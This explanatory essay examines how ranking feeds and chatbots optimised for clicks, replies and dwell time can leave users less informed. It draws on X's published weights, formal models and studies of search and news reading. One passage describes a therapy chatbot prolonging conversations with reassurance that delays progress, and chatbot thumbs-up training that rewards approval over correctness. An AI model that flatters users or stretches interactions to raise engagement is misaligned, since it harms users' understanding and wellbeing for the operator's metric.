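# Optimising AI systems for engagement when it diverges from comprehension and trust

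## What engagement signals record, and what they are taken to mean

An engagement signal is a recorded action that a person takes on an item online, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share, or the time a page stays open. Social media feeds, search engines and chatbots often use these records to learn which items or answers to show people. The records are very easy to collect because the software logs them anyway. Companies rarely have a comparable record of whether a person understood what they read, or had good reason to believe it. So engineers use engagement as a proxy, a quantity they measure and optimise in place of the one that matters.

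Engagement signals are a useful proxy for some purposes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention (whether users keep coming back over weeks or months) compared with showing the newest posts first. That evidence does not show whether such ranking also leaves people better informed, which depends partly on what the signals record.

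### How a feed puts posts in order

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large feed to describe, because the company has published much of its code. Its 2023 release was the first time a major platform had made its engagement formula public, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

When a user opens X, the software first gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 of them in the version released in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from other accounts whose posts seem to match the user's interests.

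For each candidate, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of X's August 2026 code, counts about sixty such predictions, including whether the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it. Facebook works in much the same way and, according to Meta, uses over 100 prediction models.

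The next step turns those predictions into one number. The usual ranking formula is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company has given that action. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists the weights X published on 13 August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and reporting the post −234. These weights multiply the chance that this viewer will act, not a count of what other people have already done. The day after publishing the weights, X added a note to the code to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have much effect on the score.

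In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can turn out right or wrong, from its weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. X lowered the weight for replies from 13.5 in the 2023 formula to 5 in August 2026.

The software then adjusts the scores and sorts the posts by them. X, for example, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. The user's responses to the resulting feed are added to the record that the model uses for later predictions. That record can't include clicks on posts that the feed never showed the user.

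Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live 2025 system depended on models, lists or settings missing from the published code. The 2026 release added the weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the live system runs the published code.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Take two invented posts about a new city parking charge. Post A is a one-line jab at the mayor, and post B explains who has to pay and when. Suppose the model makes these predictions for one user:

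| | Click | Reply | Long view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (the jab) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Post B (the explanation) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

If a click has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a long view 1, post A, the jab, scores 0.30 + 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.40 and ranks above post B, which scores 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.80. If the reply weight is cut to 2 and the long-view weight is raised to 3, post A scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80 and post B scores 0.20 + 0.04 + 1.20 = 1.44, so post B ranks first.

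The second set of weights favours long views, whether or not readers understand the post. Post B would get the same score if it gave the wrong date for the charge, and its score might go up if it were so badly written that people had to read it twice.

### What each signal can mean

People often click on an item to find out whether they want it, so a click does not necessarily mean that they do. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) encountered this problem in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, when they tried to infer from Twitter's logs which notifications people valued. They assumed that anyone who tapped "See less often" on a tweet did not value it, and used that assumption to work out what every other action implied. In an early version of their model, most actions appeared to make it *less* likely that the user valued the tweet, because people tended to open a tweet before deciding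 they wanted fewer like it.

Once the model allowed for that, the results looked more sensible. A click raised the estimated probability of value from 0.5 to 0.65, a reply raised it to 0.93, and a stay of more than 12 seconds raised it to 0.95. These figures depend on taking "value" to mean something close to "does not want less of this", and a person can feel that way about a tweet that misleads them.

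Likes are also ambiguous, though less obviously so. Milli and colleagues note that people use them not only to show approval but also to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation politely. Even a sincere like may not show what the person liked. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at an awards show, and who could be responding to the event, the artist or the dress.

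A share can be a recommendation or a show of loyalty to a group, and Li and Gao point out that a retweet takes one click and often no reading. They class retweets and likes as fast reactions, and replies and quotations as slow, thoughtful ones. Their data on posts about the 2024 US election give this some support. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotations for tweets linking to low-credibility sites, and 46% for tweets linking to high-credibility ones.

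Replying takes effort, but it does not always reflect thought. Milli and colleagues observe that people sometimes reply because they are angry, and authors can also write posts to draw replies. X seems to have noticed this problem. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a later code release, describes labels that remove a post's credit for predicted replies if it pushes people to respond. Mick could not confirm that X had switched the penalty on.

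Dwell time, the length of time a page, post or video stays open, has the widest range of meanings. A long stay can mean that the reader is interested, confused, or away from the screen with the tab still open. Some publishers therefore count only "active time", periods with signs of reading or interaction such as scrolling. This helps exclude time when the reader is away, but it doesn't separate interest from confusion. Design changes can also alter what the signal means. Once Twitter began to play videos automatically, a "watched" video presumably gave the company less information about the viewer.

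Short visits are also hard to interpret. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (Homma, Seki and colleagues, 2020) examined about 3.25 million clicks in Gunosy, a Japanese news app. Some 28% of visits lasted five seconds or less. When the researchers grouped users by the articles they opened, the median visit lasted about 8 seconds among followers of pop idols and models, 13 seconds for cooking and lifestyle, and 27 seconds for politics and domestic news. Someone who opens an article to see a photograph gets what they wanted almost at once. When the researchers deleted the short visits from the records, about 31% of users landed in a different interest group, so those visits contained information about what people like.

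Companies value return visits more than any other signal, but these visits are also the hardest to attribute to any one item. People come back because they were satisfied, but also out of habit, because their friends are there, or because the last answer did not solve their problem. In Milli and colleagues' data, for example, many minutes of activity in the app were strong evidence that a user valued a tweet if its notification had brought them into the app, but much weaker evidence if they were already there.

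The chatbot equivalent of the click is the thumbs-up button. It records that a user approved of an answer, and a developer can use that approval to train the model to give similar answers. The button does not record whether the answer was correct or whether the user understood it.

### Turning dwell time into a training label

Engineers know that raw clicks and raw minutes mislead, and they have ways to correct them. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Top Stories, the article feed in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The method starts from three assumptions: a given dwell time is a roughly equal sign of value for any reader and any item, because everyone gives up the same amount of time; a reader needs some minimum time to get anything from an article; and after a long while, each further second adds less.

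They normally count a click as a "valid read" if the reader stays longer than about 15 seconds, a cutoff they took from the spread of dwell times in their own system. About 19% of clicks fall below it. A flat rule would be unfair to short items and to people who rarely use the app, so a shorter stay also counts if the user has clicked on fewer than seven items in the past week, or if the stay is longer than the shortest tenth of visits to that item. No stay under five seconds counts. The Gunosy figures suggest that such exceptions matter, because a plain 15-second rule there would have excluded more than half the visits of a typical reader in the idols group.

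Valid reads then get different weights in training, according to a curve that climbs steeply around the cutoff and flattens out later:

weight = 2.319 / (1 + e^(−(T − 15)/20)) − 0.744

T is the dwell time in seconds. A 15-second read gets a weight of about 0.42 and a one-minute read about 1.35. The weight is 1.57 at both 200 seconds and ten minutes. This levelling off keeps long articles and heavy users from dominating the model's training.

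Xie and colleagues tested the method for a week on nearly five million users. The share of displayed items that people clicked rose by 2.6%, but total dwell time fell. They describe their aim as helping readers get useful information efficiently, and the label is a better guide to that than a click alone. But their test measured clicks, dwell time and the number of items shown. The method relies on an assumed link between reading for 15 seconds and learning something, which they did not check by asking readers what they had learned.

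### Comprehension, trust and their neighbours

From here on, comprehension means what a person can correctly state or infer after seeing an item. Measuring it requires a test, which for the parking post might ask whether a resident who parks on a Sunday has to pay. Readers' own sense that they understood does not count, because people can feel sure and be wrong.

Trust is willingness to rely on a source or system. Researchers measure it with surveys or by watching behaviour, such as whether people follow a system's advice. Well-placed trust rises and falls with how reliable the source or answer is, so more trust is not always better. For example, if one news site gets nine facts in ten right and another gets five in ten, a reader who relies on both equally is making a mistake, whatever their overall level of trust.

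An interpretive outcome is what a user takes away from an item: what they understood, and whether their trust in it is well placed.

Satisfaction and well-being are different from comprehension. A reader can be delighted with a false explanation, and an accurate report about flood risk on their street may teach them a lot but upset them. The difference matters because companies sometimes ask people for their opinions as well as tracking clicks. Meta concedes that "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value. Facebook surveys users on whether a post was worth their time, and one of its models predicts how likely a person is to find a news article informative. That prediction comes close to measuring comprehension, but it is still a forecast of the reader's opinion of the article.

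### Four things a company can maximise

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is looser than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can pursue a number:

| Level | How it works | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Overall figures that the company or a whole team tracks | Daily users, revenue, share of views that break the rules |
| Team goal | Effect of a team's changes over 6 to 12 months, compared with a holdout (a random group of users who do not get them) | Change in daily users, views or quality |
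| Launch test | Experiment of one or two weeks that informs whether a change goes live | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula | Score for one item and one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A company may sincerely want to keep its users for years, but its formula has to score each post in a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore have to guess which mix of clicks, replies and viewing time will bring people back. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments would have to be large, numerous and long, since a two-week launch test cannot detect harm that takes a year to appear. Ordinary usage data mix up the effect of the posts with differences between the people who see them.

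None of the four levels typically includes a test of comprehension. The closest measure is quality, which can include a score for how informative an item is. Paid raters or a classifier assign that score, and it is the same for every reader. A change that left readers more confused could pass the launch test and count towards the team's goal, as long as it did not lower clicks, visits or quality scores.

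## Why optimising engagement can lower comprehension or trust in theory

A company might raise comprehension without measuring it if the posts that get the most clicks are also the ones people understand best. Theorists have described three ways this can fail: engagement may have little to do with what matters, users may act against their own considered wishes, and authors may change what they write to suit the ranking formula.

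Most of the models concern utility, meaning how much an item benefits a user in that user's own considered judgement. They include no measure of comprehension or trust, so applying their results to either requires a further inference, which is harder to justify for some models than for others.

### Selecting on a noisy proxy

Suppose a company scores every candidate post for engagement and shows a user the top 1%. Whether people understand those posts better than average depends on r, the correlation between engagement and comprehension across all the candidates. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) analyses ranking this way and treats posts' attributes as jointly normal, which means each attribute follows a bell curve and the average of one changes linearly with the value of another.

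The rule that follows is short. If the chosen items are k standard deviations above average on the proxy, then on the target they average

r × k

standard deviations above the mean. The top 1% of a bell curve averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these results for some illustrative values of r:

| r | Average comprehension of the top 1% by engagement | Where that falls among all posts |
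|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.67 | Same as ranking by comprehension itself |
| 0.3 | +0.80 | Better than about 79% of posts |
| 0 | 0 | Average |
| −0.2 | −0.53 | Better than only about 30% of posts |

When the correlation r between engagement and comprehension is 0.3, ranking by engagement helps, but about one in five of the chosen posts is still below average on comprehension. When r is 0, ranking does no better than a random draw. When r is −0.2, ranking lowers comprehension, and choosing a smaller top share of posts lowers it further. The top 0.1% of posts then average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on engagement and therefore 0.67 below the mean on comprehension.

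Cunningham expects the correlation to be poor especially for factual claims. Engagement measures immediate reactions, which are a reasonable guide to the quality of jokes and photographs because people can judge those on the spot. Readers usually can't tell immediately whether a claim is true, so ranking by their reactions favours striking claims. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill shops with apples that look good but taste bland.

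The arithmetic assumes that the linear relationship holds for the most engaging posts. If comprehension rises with engagement among ordinary posts but falls among extreme ones, a positive overall correlation will hide the harm. The estimate of r must also use all the candidate posts, because a feed can create a negative correlation among the posts that people see. For example, if the formula already penalises poor posts, only the very engaging poor posts get through, so poor quality and high engagement will appear together even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

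Optimising even a generally sensible proxy can give users much less value than the system could provide. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a system that offers a user two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same moderate average value for everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and −1 to everybody else. If one person in 100 likes them, for instance, they are worth 99 to that person, so their average value is zero.

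The system counts one unit of engagement whenever the user picks any item. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, never recommending a niche item maximises engagement, but this makes it impossible to identify those fans. Their alternative first offers one item of each kind, then drops the niche items for users who show no taste for them. For a company that cares about the future almost as much as the present, the alternative lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. For a company that cares only about the current visit, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise utility by 29.3%.

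The loss in this model arises because a click counts once, whether the user values the item at 1 or at 99. It doesn't require anyone to act against their own interests or write clickbait. The size of the gain depends on the strong assumption that rarer tastes are more intense, so nearly all of the extra utility goes to a few people. Besbes and colleagues found that engagement and utility still conflicted under other distributions of taste, provided that few enough people liked the niche items. The equivalent for comprehension would be an explanation that most readers can skip but a few badly need, such as a list of who is exempt from a parking charge.

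### Users who keep watching what they do not want

Besbes and colleagues assume that people pick the best item on offer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption. The company in their model wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay, so it treats longer sessions as a sign that users are happier.

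Each user in the model has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and takes into account that the session may run on too long. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item before the reflective self can consider leaving. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v, the value, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
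- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self is still interested.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.

A session has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user gains nothing more but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

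session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. Here are some cases with v at 1.5 and W at 1:

| Content | p | q | Session length (items) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
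| Much more moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly more again | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two different changes each lengthen the session from five items to six, but one raises welfare to 3.0 and the other cuts it to 1.5. The company can't tell them apart from session length alone. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.71, where they peak at 7.5 items and welfare is zero. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits without warning, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

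Longer sessions therefore mean more welfare when people stay interested for longer in equally good items, but less when the items are more moreish without being more valuable. Real content often mixes the two. Suppose that moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 as p goes from 0 to 1. Welfare then peaks when p is about 0.55, but sessions keep lengthening until p is about 0.87, where welfare is back to zero.

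Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. The second case doesn't require an impulsive self. For example, a short tutorial might have items worth 4 each and satisfy people after two, while a drawn-out series has items worth 1.4 each and satisfies them after ten. With W at 1 and p at 0, the tutorial gives a welfare of 6 and the series 4, but a company that maximises session length will choose the series. This part of the model bears most directly on comprehension, since a clear explanation can end a session early.

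Maximising session length still comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

The argument about moreishness assumes that the reflective self's judgement is what the user really wants. Someone who thinks the impulsive self's enjoyment counts equally would see much less harm in the longer sessions. The argument also assumes that the impulsive self keeps control once a session has started. Design changes that interrupt that control, such as turning off autoplay or inserting breaks, reduce p. A sharp fall in viewing after such a change would be evidence that p had been high.

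Users might also retrain the algorithm by refusing tempting items. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) finds that this works only for people who plan far enough ahead, because each refusal gives up enjoyment now for better recommendations later. If a tempting video keeps someone watching for ten minutes and a useful one for four, that person has to skip the tempting video more than 60% of the time for the useful one to bring the system more viewing time. People who don't plan that far ahead get the feed that suits the company's objective. A small, deliberate signal of disinterest, such as an extra click, makes retraining the algorithm much easier.

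Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots that charge by use. A student may benefit from a long conversation, but an engineer who wants a quick answer does not. A therapy chatbot can prolong a conversation with reassurance that delays progress.

### Authors who write for the formula

The models so far take the supply of posts as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let authors respond to the ranking. Each author decides how much to invest in quality, which users like, and in gaming, which means tricks such as sensational headlines that attract engagement but make the item worse for the user. In the simplest version:

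engagement = quality + gaming

user's utility = baseline + quality − gaming/tolerance

author's cost = quality + g × gaming

The cost of gaming, g, is between 0 and 1, which is always less than the cost of quality. The platform shows the user the most engaging item that gives them a utility of at least zero, the utility of going elsewhere. Only that item's author receives a prize, which is 1.

Take two authors, a baseline and a tolerance of 1, and gaming that costs nothing. An author who invests 0.5 in quality can add 1.5 of gaming before the user refuses the item. Anyone who adds less loses to a rival who adds more, so both authors game right up to the limit. They still invest in quality, because more quality makes room for more gaming. Working the case through gives these averages for the item that the user sees:

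| Ranking rule | Quality | Gaming | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement leads creators to produce better work than random selection does, but their gaming of the metric cancels any benefit to users. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike, engagement ranking never gives them more utility than random selection, and gives them less whenever the baseline is above zero. When users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, either rule can give higher utility. With enough different kinds of user, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

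Making tricks harder can lower quality. If the effort required for gaming in the example rises from 0 to 0.5, authors put much of their effort into the gaming they need to compete, and the highest quality that any of them can achieve falls from 1 to 0.33. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, could improve quality, because authors would waste less effort on working out how to game it. But this would not necessarily help users. In the example, their average utility is about 0.08 when the effort required for gaming is 0.5, and zero when gaming takes no effort.

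The model predicts that quality and gaming will appear together, and Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,730 survey participants' ratings of tweets. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This is weak support because they measured quality by likes, and the same correlation would appear if anger itself attracted likes.

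In the model, optimising for engagement does harm because gaming is the easier way to win it. A platform that could detect the tricks and rank them down would remove the incentive to use them, and authors who cared about their reputations might avoid them anyway. For comprehension, the more important assumption is that users can tell before opening an item whether it is worth their time. Utility can't fall below zero because users refuse items that aren't. But they would still open a misleading article they expected to enjoy, so nothing in the model limits how badly informed it could leave them.

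Cunningham sketches a model in which honest publishers choose the most clickable of their true headlines, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines, true or false. Readers can't tell the two kinds of publisher apart, but they know that striking headlines are more often false, so they click on them less readily. Dishonest publishers spread their choices across the appealing headlines until no choice earns more clicks than another.

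In this outcome, headlines below a certain threshold of appeal are all true. Above the threshold, the chance that a headline is true equals the threshold divided by the headline's appeal, so a headline twice as appealing as the threshold is true half the time.

In this model, readers' trust is well placed because they discount each headline by the right amount. They would still be better off if someone removed the false headlines, because they believe an honest publisher's astonishing true story no more than a dishonest publisher's invented one. The model breaks down if readers can recognise publishers. A well-known newspaper would lose later sales if it published a false story, which Cunningham thinks is why traditional media publish fewer exaggerated claims than internet platforms carry.

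### Whether users would simply leave

The best reply to these models is that people will leave a feed that serves them badly. Cunningham reports that the leaders of platform companies would give up a substantial amount of engagement to improve long-run retention, which ranking by engagement already tends to raise. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a simple equation in which a person visits more often while the utility of the recommendations exceeds a set level, and gradually stops visiting if it stays below that level. On this view, a company that tracks retention has a commercial reason to reduce moreish content and clickbait.

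Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports the reply. They suggest that a company should look at how many people use the app as well as how long they stay. Take the earlier example, with v at 1.5 and q at 0.8, but suppose that people's alternatives vary, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5:

| p | Items per session, among visitors | Share of people who visit | Items per person, counting everyone |
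|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 52% | 3.8 |

A company that measured only session length would make its content more moreish, while one that counted everyone would leave p at zero, which is also best for users.

However, the threat of leaving guarantees people only a minimum. They stay as long as the app is slightly better than their alternative, which may be a low standard if, for example, all their friends use the same app. In Immorlica and colleagues' worked example, users stay even though they gain nothing. Competition would raise the standard, and Immorlica and colleagues expect engagement ranking to have trouble keeping users once rival platforms exist.

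Retention is also hard to optimise directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits come too late and too rarely to make good training data. The system it describes therefore learns from what users do shortly after a recommendation, including negative reactions. This improved retention in live tests, but the system still optimises a proxy for retention.

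Even optimising a perfect measure of retention would improve comprehension only to the extent that the two are correlated. To illustrate this with Cunningham's framework, suppose that a post's engagement has a correlation of 0.4 with its effect on return visits and −0.2 with how well people understand it, and that the effect on return visits and comprehension have a correlation of 0.2. The top 1% of posts by engagement would then average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean for their effect on return visits but 0.53 below it for comprehension.

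Suppose the company can also measure comprehension, and ranks posts by the mix of engagement and comprehension that best predicts return visits. This mix gives engagement a weight of 0.46 and comprehension a weight of 0.29. The top 1% of posts by this score average 1.31 above the mean for return visits and 1.08 above it for comprehension. A company that cared only about retention would then have good reason to favour posts that people understand. But it would first need to measure comprehension, and the gain depends on the assumed correlation between comprehension and return visits. If that correlation were zero, the posts chosen by the best mix would be exactly average for comprehension.

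The strength of the link probably depends on whether people discover their mistakes. If a post misleads someone about a parking charge, they get a fine and have reason to stop trusting the author. Someone misled about a distant war may never find out, and may keep reading the author's posts.

### Inferring understanding from behaviour

The models of utility apply to comprehension only where utility and comprehension rise and fall together. People can spend an hour in a way they never regret and still end up misinformed. The selection arithmetic is easier to apply because it works for any target, but using it requires a measured value of r.

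In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) explain why records of behaviour can't supply that measurement by themselves. They distinguish predicting what people will do from inferring the state of mind behind it, such as a preference or a piece of knowledge. They call the second task an inversion problem, by analogy with sonar. A submarine's crew can work out the distance to an object from the time a sound takes to return only if they know how sound travels through water. Similarly, inferring what someone wants from a click requires a theory of why people click.

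Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen based on what its owner eats. It predicts this accurately, so it always restocks the milk. But it also buys ever larger bags of Doritos for an owner who is trying to eat fewer of them, which makes the owner worse off.

More data would improve the predictions without solving the problem. Two explanations of the same topic might each keep 40 readers in 100 on the page for more than a minute. With the first, 30 of those 40 follow the argument, and with the second, 30 are lost. A system with unlimited records of reading time would learn to predict 40% for both, so its predictions would not favour the clearer one.

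*The Inversion Problem* draws its best real-world evidence from an audit of Facebook. The feed gave a lower rank to posts from friends of another race or religion, even though users said they valued those posts equally. The friend-suggestion tool, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues infer that the feed had learned from people's automatic reactions. This supports their claim that a system can wrongly treat habit as preference, but the evidence concerns what people want to see, not what they understand.

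The argument in *The Inversion Problem* would be much weaker if some recorded behaviour differed reliably between people who had understood an item and people who had not. The paper treats partial solutions of this kind as promising. For instance, researchers used eye-tracking to show that people click on the top search results partly because of their position, and engineers then corrected for this without having to know everything else in a searcher's mind. The paper also proposes asking a small sample of users directly and using their answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. To measure comprehension, those questions would have to test whether users had understood the item.

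## Whether clicks and reading time track what people understood

To find out whether people who understood something behave differently from those who didn't, researchers have to log what people do and also test what they know. Most studies that do both come from "search as learning", the study of how people learn while using search engines. A few come from research on news.

### Tests before and after a web search

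Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions*, paid online workers to research one of eleven topics, such as tornadoes, HIV or the Chinese author Sun Tzu. Each worker first took a test of 10 to 45 statements, marking each one true, false or "I don't know". They searched the web for as long as they liked, using a search page that logged their clicks, scrolling and time. They then took a final test, with a possible bonus for accuracy. The researchers removed people who never searched, gave the same answer to every statement or didn't finish, which left 468 sessions. The average score rose from 41% to 59%, and nearly 70% of people improved.

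Yu and colleagues then correlated each person's gain with what that person had done:

| Recorded behaviour | Correlation with knowledge gain |
|---|---|
| Clicks on search results | −0.009 |
| Number of pages opened | −0.018 |
| Length of the whole session | −0.020 |
| Time on the results pages | 0.039 |
| Total scrolling distance | 0.120 |
| Total active time on web pages | 0.243 |
| Longest active time on one page | 0.306 |

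The number of clicks gave almost no information about how much a person had learned. The results for time differed because the table uses different measures of it. The average session lasted 4.8 minutes, but people were active on the pages they had opened for only about two of those minutes. They spent the rest typing queries, looking through results or away from the screen, all of which count towards session length just as reading does.

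Session length also varied much more than active time (standard deviations of 5.20 and 1.52 minutes). If the rest of the session had no relation to learning, including it would shrink the correlation from 0.243 to 0.243 × 1.52/5.20, or about 0.07. The measured correlation was lower, at −0.020, but a gap that small could be partly chance in a sample of this size. Raw dwell time can also include time unrelated to learning, which would weaken its correlation in the same way.

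Even the best of these measures is a poor predictor of how much any one person learned. A correlation of 0.306 accounts for about 9% of the variation. Yu and colleagues trained several models to sort people into low, moderate and high learning gain. The most accurate model used 66 measures of behaviour and was right 47.5% of the time, compared with 38% for guessing "moderate" for everybody. A model that used only the longest and the average active time per page did almost as well, at 46.9%.

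What people already knew correlated much more strongly with their gain (−0.65). Scores on HIV, a familiar topic, rose from 66% to 72%, while scores on Orcas Island, an obscure one, rose from 35% to 66%. This is partly because a person who starts with a high score has less room to improve, but it still makes comprehension hard to infer from a log. Active time was a weaker guide to the final score (0.134 for the total) than to the gain. Someone who skims a page may have missed the point or already known it, and a platform that never tests its users before they read can't tell which.

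Behaviour also varies with the topic for reasons that have little to do with learning. *Detecting, Understanding and Supporting Everyday Learning in Web Search* (Yu, Gadiraju and Dietze, 2018) summarises a related experiment with 500 people and ten topics. The topic affected what people typed and how they moved between pages, but had no direct effect on how much they learned.

### Two tests of the same reading

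Eye trackers measure reading more directly, since they can distinguish reading along a line from quickly scanning the page. Bhattacharya and Gwizdka (2018), in *Relating Eye-Tracking Measures With Changes In Knowledge on Search Tasks*, studied 30 people and found that the amount of reading differed significantly between those whose knowledge changed more and those whose changed less.

In a larger study, the link between reading time and learning depended on the test. Gritz, Hoppe and Ewerth (2024), in *On the Influence of Reading Sequences on Knowledge Gain during Web Search*, analysed data from 106 people who took a multiple-choice test and wrote an essay before and after searching the web for information about how thunder and lightning form. People with above-average gains in their essays had read for about 199 seconds, against 162 for the others, and had read about 800 words, against 590.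 On the multiple-choice test, the people who gained more had read for slightly less time, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two tests often gave different results for the same person. Only 58 of the 106 people were on the same side of the average in both, when about 51 would be expected if the tests were unrelated. Multiple-choice questions ask people to recognise an answer, while an essay requires them to produce and connect ideas, so it isn't surprising that longer reading helped more with the essay. But Gritz and colleagues made many comparisons, and the difference in reading time could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.04). They also note that it contradicts a 2019 study by Bhattacharya and Gwizdka. *Information-seeking process and clinical scenario solving*, a study in nursing education, found that longer searches went with more learning in both of its clinical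 cases. Most likely, active reading is associated with somewhat more learning, but the size of the link is uncertain and may vary with the test.

### Many readers of one article

Many news publishers judge articles by how long people read them. Chartbeat's *How Engaged Time Affects Reading Comprehension*, from the mid-2010s, is an early attempt to find out whether that time tracks what readers understood. Chartbeat had a commercial interest in the result because it sells publishers the software that measures "engaged time", its name for active time.

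Chartbeat first ran a pilot that paid participants to read an article and answer questions. They read for about ten times as long as ordinary visitors, presumably because they felt they were being paid to be careful. For the main study, it therefore gave about 1,000 people a simple site with eight articles and a button for moving between them, and let them read as much or as little as they liked for five minutes. It then asked them about one article, an opinion piece on Iranian air strikes.

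| Question | Correct, under 15 seconds | Correct, over a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The author's main point | 42% | 81% |
| A detail from the first paragraph | 39% | 81% |
| A detail from near the end | 27% | 44% |

The figures for the last question are what we would expect if most people hadn't read that far, since guessing alone would give 25%. The second row is more surprising, because the first paragraph takes only a few seconds to read, yet people who stayed for over a minute were twice as likely to remember a fact from it. They may have been more careful or interested to begin with, or have known more about Iran. The rest of the article may also have helped them remember the fact. Chartbeat says the study does not show causation and that the numbers would differ for other articles.

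Readers who stayed longer were also more likely to agree with the author. The piece may have persuaded them, or people who already agreed may have been happier to keep reading. Time spent on an opinion piece can therefore track both approval and comprehension, and researchers can't separate the two using reading times alone.

How absorbed people are in a story differs from how long they spend on it, and it predicts what they remember less reliably than one might expect. In *Antecedents and learning outcomes of online news engagement*, O'Brien (2017) defined engagement as how deeply a person invests thought, time or feeling in a story. Participants received two human-interest stories as video, audio, narrative text or a transcript, then answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions. O'Brien expected format to strongly affect engagement, and more engaged people to remember more. The results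 did not fully support either hypothesis.

### Comparing readers and comparing articles

Chartbeat compared people who had read the same article, whereas a feed has to compare different articles to decide which to show. These comparisons can give opposite results. People who spend longer on a given article may understand it better, even if the articles people spend longest on are the ones they understand least.

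Take two invented articles about a new parking charge, one clear and one rambling. Each has equal numbers of quick and slow readers:

| Article | Reader | Reading time | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Quick | 20 seconds | 60% |
| Clear | Slow | 40 seconds | 80% |
| Rambling | Quick | 60 seconds | 30% |
| Rambling | Slow | 120 seconds | 50% |

For both articles, slow readers score 20 points higher than quick ones. But readers of the clear article score 70% on average after 30 seconds, while readers of the rambling one score 40% after 90 seconds. A feed that ranked by average reading time would put the rambling article first.

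The general rule uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises:

overall covariance = average covariance within articles + covariance between the articles' averages

In the example, this comes to −250 = 200 − 450. A study like Chartbeat's estimates the first term on the right, but a ranking formula's effect on comprehension depends mainly on the second.

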